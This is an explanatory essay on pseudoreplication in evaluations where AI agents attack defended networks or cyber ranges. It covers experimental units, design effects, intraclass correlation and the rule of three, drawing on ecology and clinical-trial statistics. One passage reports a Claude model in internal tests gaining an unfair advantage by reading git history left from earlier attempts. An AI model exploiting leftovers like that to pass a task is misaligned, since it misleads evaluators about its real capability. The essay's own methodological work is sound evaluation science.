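# Pseudoreplication in AI Cyberattack Tests: Repeated Runs Against One Defender Team or Range

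## What counts as one trial when an AI agent attacks a defended network

AI companies and government institutes measure how well an AI model can hack by having it attack a network. The model works as an agent. Software around it, usually called a scaffold or harness, gives it a goal and a set of tools, then repeatedly executes the commands it writes and returns the results. One complete attempt is called a run. Repeating a run requires only computing time, which costs far less than a new network or a new team of defenders, so evaluators tend to collect many runs against few targets. This imbalance can lead to pseudoreplication, the statistical mistake of treating repeated measurements of one thing as if they came from several things. An analyst who makes this mistake reports more certainty than the data can support.

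In a hypothetical test, an agent attacks one company network 40 times, with the same defender team on watch each time. In 20 of the runs, it copies a protected customer database before anyone shuts it out.

The defender team (or "blue team") monitors and protects the network during a run. It usually consists of people, but in some recent tests it consists of AI agents. Its detection setup includes sensors that record activity on the machines and the connections between them, rules that turn some of those records into alerts, and a console where the alerts arrive. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), for example, placed an AI defender on the machine that gathers a network's logs and gave it three existing security products. The networks were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or AI agents can practise attack and defence without harming a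 real business.

An analyst who wants a margin of error for the 50% success rate will probably reach for the standard error, which estimates how far an average typically strays from the true value from one sample to the next. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula, where p is the observed success rate and n the number of observations:

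SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.5 and n = 40, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 34% to 66%. The 95% means that if someone repeated the whole exercise many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in every 100 intervals would contain the true value.

Whether the 95% interval is justified depends on what repeating the exercise means. If it means another 40 runs at the same network, with the same team and the same alert rules, the interval is a reasonable one for the agent's long-run success rate against that team. If it means attacking a different company, with other staff and other weaknesses, there is no basis for the 95%, because the 40 results contain no information about how much companies differ. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees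 only "50%, give or take 16" can't tell which was meant.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for question-and-answer benchmarks. Its *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance across all similar questions). The two need different intervals. Some pairs of models that differ significantly on the fixed questions do not differ significantly once the interval accounts for which questions happened to be in the set. In statistics, a claim's target population is the set of things it is meant to cover. For the 34% to 66% interval, that population is future runs against one team.

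### The experimental unit

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, illustrates this problem with eight mesh bags of maple leaves that a researcher leaves together on a lake bed for a month, one metre down, to see how fast leaves rot at that depth. The average over the eight bags is a fair estimate for that spot but a poor basis for a statement about the lake's whole one-metre contour, since nobody has measured how decay varies along it. The problem is worse if the researcher puts eight more bags at a single spot ten metres down and runs a significance test to compare the depths. A positive result shows only that the two spots differ, and two spots at the same depth could have differed just as much.

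Hurlbert treats the bags as measuring instruments and the locations as the experimental units. A recent guide for laboratory scientists, *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that a researcher can independently assign to a treatment, and the observational unit as the smallest entity that yields a measurement. Sample size is the number of experimental units. In the 40-run case, each run corresponds to a leaf bag and the defended network to a location on the lake bed. For a claim about defenders in general, the 40 runs therefore provide 40 measurements but a sample size of one.

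Hurlbert formally defines pseudoreplication as testing for a treatment effect with an error term that does not suit the hypothesis. The error term is the random variation against which the analyst judges a difference. Read strictly, this definition does not quite fit the 40-run case, which makes no comparison. However, Hurlbert attributes the error in studies that only measure to sampling a smaller space than the conclusion covers, and that does fit the 40-run case. Hurlbert also uses the term "implicit pseudoreplication" for cases where researchers skip the significance test, report confidence intervals, and then discuss the gap between the intervals as though they had tested it.

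On this account, the fault lies in the combination of design and analysis. Leaving eight bags at one spot, or attacking one team 40 times, becomes a problem only when someone uses the results to draw a conclusion about lakes or defenders in general. In Hurlbert's survey, 48 of the 101 ecological field experiments that used inferential statistics contained this mistake. Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the rule, and *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* is one objection from within ecology.

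Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines every attempt at a task as a "trial", which is sensible for an engineer tracking how often an agent completes that task, but the word has a stronger meaning for a statistician. Below, "run" means an attempt, and "trial" means only something that counts towards the sample size.

Real tests are often structured like the invented one, though most have no defenders. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave one Anthropic model ten attempts at a single range, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a later exercise, AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. Those runs provide a lot of evidence about the two networks, but the sample size is only two for questions about networks in general.

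### Simple, temporal and sacrificial pseudoreplication

Hurlbert's paper named three forms of the error. Hurlbert (1993), in *Dragging Statistical Malpractice into the Sunshine*, later described the error as among the most common mistakes in experimental ecology. Each form has an obvious counterpart in security testing.

In simple pseudoreplication, each treatment is applied to only one experimental unit, which is then measured many times. Suppose a vendor tests a new detection product by installing it at one company while a second company keeps its old product, and an agent attacks each company 20 times. The agent gets into the second company more often, and the difference is statistically significant. The difference between the companies may well be real, but the second company might also patch its servers more slowly or have nobody on shift at night, and the test can't separate those effects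 from the effect of the product.

Extra runs make this problem worse. Hurlbert gives the example of a herbicide assumed to have no effect on the beetles in a field. One half of the field happens to hold 52 beetles per square metre and the other half 50. A researcher sprays one half and compares the two. With 10 samples from each half, the chance of finding a false effect is 9%, against the 5% the test is supposed to allow. With 100 samples it is 42%, and with 300 it is 88%. If the researcher instead divides the field into many small plots and sprays a random selection of them, the chance stays at 5% however many plots there are. So if two companies differ at all in how hard they are to break into, enough runs will "prove" that the product works or that it does harm.

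In temporal pseudoreplication, the analyst measures one unit repeatedly and counts each date as a replicate. For example, an agent attacks the same team every Monday for ten weeks, and the analyst reports ten trials. Successive measurements of one unit are bound to be correlated, and human staff may also learn from one week to the next. Repeated attacks are a good way to track how a team changes, but the sample is still one team.

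In sacrificial pseudoreplication, the researcher tests several independent units under each condition but then pools their measurements. For example, three teams might use the new product and three the old one, with the agent attacking each team ten times and the analyst pooling the results into 30 runs against 30. Pooling discards information the analysis needs about how much teams with the same product differ from one another. It also gives the most weight to whichever unit has the most measurements. In Hurlbert's made-up example, a researcher tests whether foxes affect the sex ratio of voles, using two plots with foxes and two without. Males make up 63% and 56% of the catch in one pair of plots, and 60% and 43% in the other. Pooled, the comparison is 61% against 44%, which is significant on a standard test. But the 43% plot supplied 227 of the 252 animals in its pair. Averaged plot by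 plot, the figures are 59.5% and 51.5%, a gap well within the variation between plots.

Only the last of the three can be fixed by reanalysing the existing data team by team, while fixing the other two requires more defenders.

### What the runs share

Runs against one target share many features, and some of these, most obviously the network's own flaws, can settle the result before the agent issues a command. Balassone and colleagues ran 20 experiments with one attacking model, ten on a simulated enterprise network and ten on a simulated military one. The attacker compromised the enterprise network in all ten runs, while every run on the military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The experimenters varied the hacking group that the attacker imitated and the model that defended, but neither changed who won. They attributed the difference to the networks' layouts. The enterprise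 network was open inside and had preset passwords that the attacker could find, while the military one kept its segments apart. If they had used only the enterprise network, the formula above would have given a success rate of 100% with a standard error of zero.

Detection rules also stay the same across runs. A rule that flags rapid scanning will flag it every time, and a blind spot in the sensors will be there in every run. The runs also share staffing conditions, such as how many people read the alerts, how experienced they are, and whether the person on duty has the authority to disconnect a server.

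Earlier runs can also affect later ones. Anthropic warns that leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make attempts fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. Leftovers can also help the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic's model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the git history, a log of past changes to code, from previous attempts. Restoring the network from a clean copy before every run prevents this carryover, but the flaws, rules and staff stay the same, so even perfectly isolated runs are repeated measurements of the same defender.

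Runs can also share test infrastructure, which is easy to overlook. Another Anthropic engineering post describes coding agents that begin by installing software. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the machine runs out of memory before the agent starts writing its solution. An agent that uses a leaner method avoids the problem. Someone chose the memory limit once, and it applies to every run. Hurlbert raises the same concern about aquaria that share a filter or a heater, where a single breakdown can be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

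Finally, the runs share an attacker, with the same model, prompt and tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes five "independent trajectories" on an AISI range, all with the same standard type of agent and much the same hacking toolkit. "Independent" is accurate if it means that each attempt starts afresh. The shared attacker is a problem for claims about AI attackers in general, but not for claims about that particular agent, since the agent is what is being tested.

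### Luck within a run and differences between defenders

Even with everything on that list held fixed, two runs can end differently. A language model generates its words partly by chance, a process called sampling, so an agent may go for the mail server in one run and the backup server in the next. Timing can also vary, and a noisy scan might finish a minute before an analyst comes back to the console or a minute after. Repetition is the right way to deal with this randomness within a run, because over 40 runs the good and bad luck largely cancel out.

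Differences between defenders do not cancel, because rerunning the agent never draws a new defender. Miller sets out the algebra for benchmark questions, and it carries over if defenders take the place of questions. Each result is the agent's true success rate against that defender plus a random part with an average of zero. Give each of m randomly chosen defenders K runs, and the variance of the overall average (the square of its standard error) is

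( between-defender variance + within-run variance / K ) / m

Between-defender variance measures how much the agent's true success rate differs from one team to another. Increasing K, the number of runs per team, reduces only the within-run part of the variance in the estimated success rate. The between-defender part shrinks only as m, the number of teams, grows, and in the 40-run case m is 1.

Miller's illustration assumes that true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If defender teams varied that much, the variance between teams would be 1/12, and the average variance between runs against the same team would be 1/6. One run against one randomly chosen team would then estimate the average success rate across all teams with a standard error of 50 percentage points. Forty runs against that team would reduce it to just under 30, and a million runs would leave it at 29. An analyst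 who treated the 40 runs as independent would report 8. Real defenders may well be more alike than this, which would make the true standard error smaller. A formula gives the number of independent trials the 40 runs are worth, based on how alike the teams are.

Benchmark builders have begun to guard against the same error. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave most of their language models 225 short scenarios, 30 times each. They cite Hurlbert to explain why they analyse scenarios rather than individual answers. Counting every answer separately would have raised the apparent sample from 225 to 6,750 per model and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Analysing by scenario still left them with 225 units, whereas a test against a single defender team or range has only one.

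The analyst's 40 runs all tested the same defender team. The agent succeeded in 20 of them, which is what we would expect if every company's team would lose to it about half the time. But we would expect the same result if most teams would nearly always stop the agent, a few would hardly ever stop it, and this team happened to fall in between.

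## Which claims need more than one defender

That ambiguity matters a great deal if an analyst wants to advise other companies, but hardly matters if the analyst only wants to know how this company would fare. Ecologists have argued since 1984 about how to separate claims about the cases studied from claims about other cases, and psychologists who study language have had much the same argument about words.

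### The argument over single lakes

Hurlbert did not object to measuring one spot repeatedly, only to generalising from it. In *Pseudoreplication capstone* (2010), he added that many ecologists have drawn valid conclusions from a single lake or watershed.

Oksanen (2001), in *Logic of experiments in ecology*, objected that requiring replicates pushes ecologists towards systems small enough to copy, such as jars of microbes, when the important questions concern forests and lakes. Oksanen also drew on Karl Popper's view that scientists learn by trying to refute conjectures. On this view, a prediction covers every system of some class, so a researcher can test it on any one of them. If the predicted change is far larger than the ordinary variation between systems, one treated lake and one untreated lake are normally enough. Other researchers can repeat the experiment elsewhere, and someone can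 combine the results later.

Oksanen put the reasoning into a formula:

p₀ = p_w + p_l − p_w · p_l

Here p₀ is the probability of seeing the observed difference when the treatment has no effect. It has two components: p_w, the probability that measurement error and random variation within the sites would produce the difference, and p_l, the probability that some local factor other than the treatment would. Statistics can provide p_w, but estimating p_l requires knowledge of the system. Where experienced ecologists agree that p_l is close to zero, the statistical result is sufficient.

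The formula shows how much extra runs can help a security test. In the earlier example of two companies with different detection products, suppose 20 runs against each bring p_w down to 1%. If there is a 30% chance that some other difference between the companies would explain the gap, p₀ is about 31%. Ten times as many runs might reduce p_w to almost nothing, but p₀ would still be 30%. So even on the critic's account, someone has to argue that local factors don't matter. That would be hard to argue after the experiment by Balassone and colleagues, in which one network was compromised in every run and the other in none.

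Hurlbert's reply, *On misinterpretations of pseudoreplication and related matters*, focused on cases where the treatment has no effect. As with the beetles, enough measurements on one unit per treatment make a false positive almost certain. If the researcher assigned the treatments at random, the false effect has an even chance of pointing in the predicted direction. Chance alone would then appear to confirm a theory half the time, compared with 2.5% of the time in a properly replicated test at the usual 5% level. Hurlbert also doubted that combining many such studies would help much, because combining noisy estimates produces another noisy estimate.

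In a rejoinder, *The devil lies in details*, Oksanen conceded that researchers who present an unreplicated contrast as a statistically demonstrated treatment effect deserve the criticism, and that a neutral name such as "experimental events" might suit these studies better. Oksanen still held that a researcher may credit the treatment when the size and timing of a change make every other explanation implausible. To judge that, Oksanen first monitored the study systems to learn how far they drift when left alone, then tested predictions of much larger changes. An evaluator with one defender team has no comparable record of how much teams differ.

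Cottenie and De Meester (2003), in *Comment to Oksanen (2001)*, tried to reconcile the two. Oksanen quotes them as saying that one sample is enough to confirm something about an individual system, but that inference about a population needs replication. This distinction seems right for security tests.

Schank and Koehnle reopened the matter in 2009 with *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*. In their follow-up, *An Ancient Black Art*, Koehnle and Schank (2009) argued that the standard advice on ensuring independence can itself cause problems in design and analysis. In one example, they argued that measurements of fish in a shared pond are independent because measuring one fish provides no information about the size of the next. Hurlbert answered that nobody can judge independence without both a data set and a stated hypothesis. For example, if a researcher sprays one of two plots with herbicide,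 random samples of insects from the plots are independent for testing whether the plots differ, but not for testing whether herbicide matters.

In the fish example, a large first fish raises the expected size of the second only for an observer who doesn't already know the typical size of fish in that pond. If the observer knows only about ponds in general, the large fish suggests that fish grow large in this one. Similarly, the result of one run against a defender team helps predict the next only for someone who doesn't already know how runs against that team typically turn out.

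Later critics have mostly attacked how reviewers apply the idea. Colegrave and Ruxton (2018) recommended using biological insight and pragmatism to judge whether shared conditions could plausibly have produced a result. *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn* describes a study of vegetation on either side of a single fence on a Scottish farm, with livestock on only one side. One journal rejected the study for pseudoreplication and another delayed it, although the researchers had said they were testing for a difference across that fence, not for the effect of grazing. They separated what they could infer statistically from what they believed as ecologists, and this is a reasonable model for anyone reporting results from one range.

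The same article cites evidence that the harm from pseudoreplication depends on what is measured. Ramage and colleagues compared neighbouring plots of tropical forest and calculated how often an analyst would wrongly find an effect of logging. The rate was 0% for the mix of tree species and 69% for the mix of stingless bees. If comparing defender teams is like comparing the tree mix, one team may fairly represent the rest, but forty runs against one team can't show whether it does.

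### Words as a sample of language

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Suppose a researcher times 50 people as they read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and finds that they read the nouns faster. The usual analysis averaged over the words and tested whether the difference was consistent across people. This treated the words as a fixed effect, as if these 40 were the only ones of interest. But the researcher wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general, and a different 40 words might have given a different result. The words should therefore be treated as a random effect, a sample from a larger set, and the analysis has to allow for variation among words as well as among people. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* traces the point back to Coleman in 1964 and extends it to faces, voices and logic problems, while noting that ignoring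 the variation is not always an error.

Researchers often run one test across people, which yields a statistic called F₁, and another across words, which yields F₂. Passing both tests may look like enough. Clark's remedy combines them:

min F′ = F₁ · F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ and F₂ both equal 5, each test passes the conventional threshold of roughly 4, but min F′ is 2.5. Schuurman (2011) gives an example from a study of repetition in which the effect was significant across people and marginal across words, but min F′ was not significant (p = 0.195).

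Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* to measure how often each test gives a false positive. In extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone did so at least ten times as often as intended. Forster and Dickinson also found that min F′ is very conservative when the words differ little from one another, so a researcher who uses it can miss real effects.

Raaijmakers and colleagues objected in 1999 that experimenters seldom draw words at random. As Schuurman summarises the argument, experimenters usually match the words in each condition for properties such as length, or counterbalance them so that every word appears in every condition. Doing this carefully removes most of the bias in F₁, the test across people, which is then enough on its own.

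In a security test, the runs correspond to the people and the defender teams to the words. The objection has some force here, because evaluators rarely draw defenders at random either and instead use whichever team is available. But its remedy works only for comparisons. Having two models attack the same team prevents one from benefiting from an easier opponent, but it doesn't support a claim about how often either model would succeed elsewhere.

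Psychologists have also repeated the philosophical part of the ecologists' dispute. Daniël Lakens holds, much as Oksanen did, that researchers state a hypothesis first and use data only to test it. Yarkoni, in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)*, replied that anyone who uses inferential statistics is already generalising from a sample.

### Sampling and assignment

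Economists face this problem when they decide whether to use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among results from the same cluster, such as a school or a defender team. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2023), Abadie, Athey and colleagues argued that the decision depends on how the researcher sampled the data and assigned the treatment. They rejected the common habit of clustering whenever results within a group look alike, because correlation within groups does not settle the question.

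If a researcher samples workers at random from a whole country and tosses a coin for each one to decide who gets training, the researcher doesn't need to cluster by region when estimating the training's effect, even though wages will be correlated within regions. If the researcher had first picked a few regions and then sampled workers inside them, the choice of regions would add uncertainty about the country as a whole. Assigning training to whole regions would also add uncertainty. Abadie and colleagues also showed that the usual clustered standard errors can be far too large when the sample contains a large share of the population's clusters.

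Whether one defender team is a large enough sample depends on the population the claim covers. If a bank has one security team and wants to know only about that team, 40 runs against it sample the entire population of defenders, and differences between teams don't matter. A regulator that uses the same 40 runs to study all banks has sampled only one cluster out of hundreds.

When a test compares two things, the experimental unit depends on how they are assigned. A detection product goes to a whole team at once, so every run against that team shares it and the team is the unit. An evaluator can choose the attacking model separately for each run, so the run is the unit for comparing models against that team. The researcher's main interest does not change the unit. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020) discusses experiments in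 which scientists give a drug to pregnant rodents but want to know about the pups. The mothers are the genuine replicates, however many pups each has.

### Five claims about an attacking agent

These arguments give different answers for five claims that an evaluator might want to make.

| Claim | Experimental unit | Do many runs against one defender suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do this at all | The run | Yes, and one genuine success is enough |
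| It succeeds at a given rate on this range | The run, if each starts from a clean reset | Yes |
| It succeeds at a given rate against defenders of this kind | The defender team | No |
| Model A attacks better than model B | The run, for this team; the team, for defenders in general | Only for this team, and only if both models attacked it |
| The agent cannot beat such defenders | The defender team | No, although one success refutes the claim |

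The claim that an agent can beat a staffed defence at all needs only one defender. If an agent steals a database from a network that a team is defending, later failures elsewhere don't change the fact that agents can do this. Oksanen's logic applies here, because one success refutes the universal statement that agents never get past a staffed defence. The evaluator still has to check that the success was genuine and that the agent did not, for instance, use a password left behind by an earlier run. The claim also covers only the defence the agent beat, so a success against a tired night shift doesn't show that the agent can beat a good team.

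**It succeeds at a given rate on this range.** Evaluators who report results from a single range have a good defence available: once the range is fixed, the runs are independent. Write θ for the agent's true success rate on that range, and score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The result of run k is then

Y_k = θ + e_k

where e_k is the luck of that run. On a fixed range θ is a constant. If the luck in one run has no connection with the luck in another, the covariance between any two results, which measures how far they move together, is zero. The ordinary standard error is then correct, and the 34% to 66% interval from the 40-run example is a sound statement about that network and team.

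This argument depends on a clean reset between runs. Suppose that in run 12 the agent creates an administrator account, nobody removes it, and the agent finds it again in each of the next 28 runs. The formula would count those 28 successes as separate pieces of evidence, although they all follow from one lucky event. A reset prevents this, but human defenders still remember the last attack. If they improve during the test, θ changes from run to run, and the average mixes the team's earlier and later performance. Plotting the results in order is an easy check, since long streaks or a steady trend would suggest that runs are affecting one another.

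**It succeeds at a given rate against defenders of this kind.** Here the same defence fails. The evaluator could have tested any of several teams, so θ is no longer a constant. It has one value for the team in the test and other values for the rest. Every run against the chosen team contains the same θ, and across the population of teams the covariance between two runs is

Cov(Y_j, Y_k) = Var(θ)

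which is the between-defender variance. It is zero only if the agent does equally well against every team. A clean reset does not change this. Saying that the runs are "independent once the range is fixed" is accurate, but fixing the range also fixes the population to which the result applies.

Testing more teams is necessary for this claim but may not be sufficient. "Defenders of this kind" needs a definition clear enough to decide whether a given team belongs, and the tested teams need to resemble the others that do. Ten hospital teams that volunteered because they were proud of their record would still give a poor estimate for hospitals in general, even if the analyst handled the standard errors carefully.

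**Model A attacks better than model B.** If the two models faced different teams, the test has one unit per treatment and Hurlbert's warning applies in full. It is much better to have both models attack the same team, in random order and with a reset each time. Suppose A succeeds in 28 of 40 runs and B in 16 of 40. The gap is 30 percentage points with a standard error of about 11, which is good evidence that A attacks that team better.

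If model A beats model B in repeated runs against one defender team, that is weaker evidence about how they compare against other teams. B may tend to use a scanning tool that this team's alert rules catch, and it could come out ahead against a team without those rules. Even a gap of 40 successes to none would not exclude this, since one rule can stop every run by one model and none by the other. To support the claim that A is better in general, the evaluator needs to measure the gap between A and B on each of several teams, and the sample size is the number of teams. Differences in overall defensive strength cancel in this comparison, so the only variation left between teams is in the size and direction of the gap. If that variation is small, comparing the models will take fewer teams than estimating either model's success rate.

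Repeated runs against one team are poor evidence that an agent cannot beat defenders of that kind, which is the claim most likely to reassure people. One success against any team in the population would refute the claim. A long series of failures gives only an upper limit on how often the agent succeeds, and that limit may apply only to the team tested.

### No successes in 30 runs

Suppose the agent attacks one team 30 times and fails every time. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which is clearly wrong. The standard alternative is to ask how high the true rate could be before 30 straight failures became surprising. If the agent succeeds with probability p in each independent run, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

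(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 30 runs, the rule gives 10%, and the exact limit is 9.5%.

The calculation uses the same success probability, p, for all 30 runs. That is reasonable for repeated attacks on one team, so the evaluator can say the agent's success rate against this team is probably below 10%. A claim about defenders in general needs more teams, because p differs from team to team and the 30 runs sampled only one value.

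If the agent always beats 40% of teams and never beats the other 60%, an evaluator who picks one team at random has a 60% chance of seeing 30 failures in 30 runs. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 10% on the success rate, even though the average across teams is 40%. A thousand runs against that team would lower the limit to 0.3%, but the average would still be 40%.

In the worst case, each team either always wins or always loses, so repeated attacks on one randomly chosen team count as a single trial. If the agent fails them all, the equation with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95% on its average success rate across teams, at the usual confidence level. Thirty failures against 30 randomly chosen teams, with one run against each, would lower that limit to 9.5%. Real teams probably differ less sharply, in which case 30 runs against one team provide more information than one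 trial, but the evaluator can't tell how much more from those runs alone.

Oksanen's argument does not justify the claim. Oksanen would test a universal statement like "the agent cannot beat such defenders" on a single case, but only if the prediction is unlikely to come true unless the theory behind it is right. In the example above, the claim is false for 40% of teams and still passes the test 60% of the time.

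An evaluator who can test against only one defender team might do better to choose a weak one. If the agent fails 30 times against defenders whom everyone considers poor, it seems likely to fail against better ones too. This inference depends on the weak team also being worse at stopping this particular agent, and a team with a poor reputation may still have an alert rule that catches it.

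## How many independent trials repeated runs are worth

The more defender teams differ, the less 40 runs against one team reveal about the others. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, which is the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters (here, defender teams). If ρ is known, a short formula converts any number of runs into an equivalent number of independent trials.

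### From runs to trials

Suppose an evaluator draws k defender teams at random from the target population, and the agent attacks each of them m times, with a clean reset before every run. (The earlier formula adapted from Miller used m for the number of teams. From here on, k counts teams and m counts runs per team, as is usual in work on clustered trials.) As before, the result of each run, 1 or 0, is the agent's true success rate against that team (θ_i for team i) plus the luck of the run. The true rates vary around an overall average μ with variance σ_b², the between-defender variance. The luck has an average variance of σ_w². Luck averages zero whichever team the evaluator draws, so the two variances add up to the total variance, σ². For outcomes of 0 or 1, the total is μ(1 − μ), or 0.25 when the average success rate is 50%. Then

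ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

ρ is the correlation between any two runs against the same team. At ρ = 0, runs against the same team are as unrelated as runs against different teams. At ρ = 1, all observations within a cluster, here the runs against one team, are identical (Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge, 2015, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*).

In this notation, the earlier formula for the variance of the overall success rate is (σ_b² + σ_w²/m)/k. Since σ_b² equals ρσ² and σ_w² equals (1 − ρ)σ², it becomes

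Var = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/m] / k

If all km runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/(km). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, a term that the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 is what a run would contribute on its own, and the rest is its overlap with the other m − 1 runs against the same team. Kish's effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect:

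Effective sample size = km / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

In the 40-run case, if ρ = 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 40 runs are worth about 3.1 independent trials. If the average success rate is 50%, teams' true rates typically lie about 27 percentage points from that average, and the standard error for a claim about defenders in general is about 28 points.

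Spreading the same 40 runs over eight teams, with five runs each, reduces the design effect to 2.2. The effective sample size rises to about 18 and the standard error falls to 12 points. With one run against each of 40 teams, the effective sample size is 40 and the standard error is 8 points. The naive formula gives a standard error of 8 points for all three designs. A 95% interval based on the single team would extend 55 points either side of 50%, covering the whole range from 0 to 100%.

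These figures assume the same number of runs against every team. If one team faced 26 of the 40 runs and seven others faced two each, the pooled average would be worth only about 6.7 trials, because it would mostly reflect that one team. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a correction for uneven clusters based on how much their sizes vary.

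Data from coding tests fit the formula well. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, five times each under each of two prompts. The problems correspond to defender teams. At the median ρ of 0.744, the formula predicts that pooling all the runs makes intervals about 1.99 times too narrow for a claim about new problems. Zhou and colleagues found a factor of 2.05 when they resampled whole problems from their data.

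They also found that the pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide for a claim about those 99 problems alone, because it treats lasting differences in difficulty as random variation. The naive standard error would likewise be too large for a claim about only the eight defender teams tested. At ρ = 0.3, the correct value is 6.6 points, slightly below the naive 8.

### The ceiling on one team

As m grows, (1 − ρ)/m shrinks towards zero and the effective sample size approaches k/ρ. Runs against one team are therefore worth at most 1/ρ independent trials, however many there are. At ρ = 0.3 the limit is 3.3 trials. Ten runs are already worth 2.7 and 40 are worth 3.1, so runs beyond the first ten add little. One run against each of four teams is worth four trials, which is more than any number of runs against one team can provide at this ρ.

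In the earlier illustration, where true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the variances are 1/12 and 1/6, so ρ is 1/3 and the ceiling is three. The table shows other values. Its second column gives the standard deviation of teams' true success rates, in percentage points, when the average is 50%.

| ρ | Spread of teams' true rates | Trials that 40 runs against one team are worth | Standard error, in points | Ceiling for one team (1/ρ) | Trials that 8 teams × 5 runs are worth |
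|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11 | 13.6 | 14 | 20 | 33.3 |
| 0.1 | 16 | 8.2 | 18 | 10 | 28.6 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 4.5 | 23 | 5 | 22.2 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 3.1 | 28 | 3.3 | 18.2 |
| 1/3 | 29 | 2.9 | 30 | 3 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 2.0 | 36 | 2 | 13.3 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 1.2 | 45 | 1.25 | 9.5 |

Zhou and colleagues measured the same ceiling on their coding problems. The median across models was 1.34, so unlimited repeated runs would have narrowed a typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. On average, models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out.

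The effective sample size describes the precision of an average, so it should not simply replace n in the rule of three when an agent has failed every time. Calculating an upper limit on the average success rate across teams requires an assumption about how the rates vary between teams. Suppose the true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for proportions, with ρ = 0.3. Thirty straight failures against one team then put the upper limit on the average at about 41%, compared with 9.5% for that team alone. A thousand straight failures against the same team would lower the limit on the average only to about 20%.

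Medical researchers often meet this ceiling because the number of clinics or villages in a trial is fixed. Hemming and colleagues planned a trial of support workers for new mothers in the English West Midlands, with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. Detecting a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% would take 385 women per arm if they were independent. Because women in the same team are correlated, the trial needs more than 385 × ρ teams per arm. Similar trials made both 0.005 and 0.07 plausible values of ρ. At 0.005 the minimum is about 2 teams, so 20 are plenty. If ρ is 0.07, it rises to about 27, and 20 teams would be too few however many women each one enrolled.

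An evaluator can make the same check before testing a detection product. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the agent's success rate from 50% to 30%, the evaluator would need about 91 independent runs per product. At ρ = 0.3, this means at least 28 teams using each product, however often the agent attacks them. With few teams, even a much smaller ρ can leave the test too weak to reliably detect a large difference. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clusters per arm can't reach 80% power for a difference of half a standard deviation if ρ exceeds 0.079. At success rates near 50%, half a standard deviation is 25 percentage points.

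Repeating runs still makes sense when teams are expensive. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, show that for a fixed total number of runs, the best plan is to use as many different tasks as possible. But their budget counts only runs. Zhou and colleagues add the cost of acquiring each problem, and with teams in place of problems their result becomes

Best m = √[ (1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of a team / cost of a run) ]

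If a team costs $20,000 to bring in, a run costs $200 and ρ is 0.3, about 15 runs per team is best. A budget of $230,000 then pays for ten teams with 15 runs each, worth about 29 independent trials. The same money would buy 1,050 runs against one team, worth 3.3 independent trials, or single runs against 11 teams, worth 11.

### Choosing a value for ρ

Runs against one team aren't enough to estimate ρ. They give an estimate of that team's θ and of the luck around it, but estimating σ_b², the variance of θ across teams, requires at least two teams. Jamshidi-Naeini, Golzarri-Arroyo and colleagues (2023), in *Only one cluster per condition is an invalid design*, raised this problem about a Thai study of older adults with depression. The study had assigned one cluster to each condition, which left zero degrees of freedom, meaning no independent information for estimating how clusters differ.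 They asked for the study to be labeled "quasi-experimental". A similar commentary on a weight-training trial, *Impact of resistance training intensity on body composition*, calls for a published correction or a retraction and replacement.

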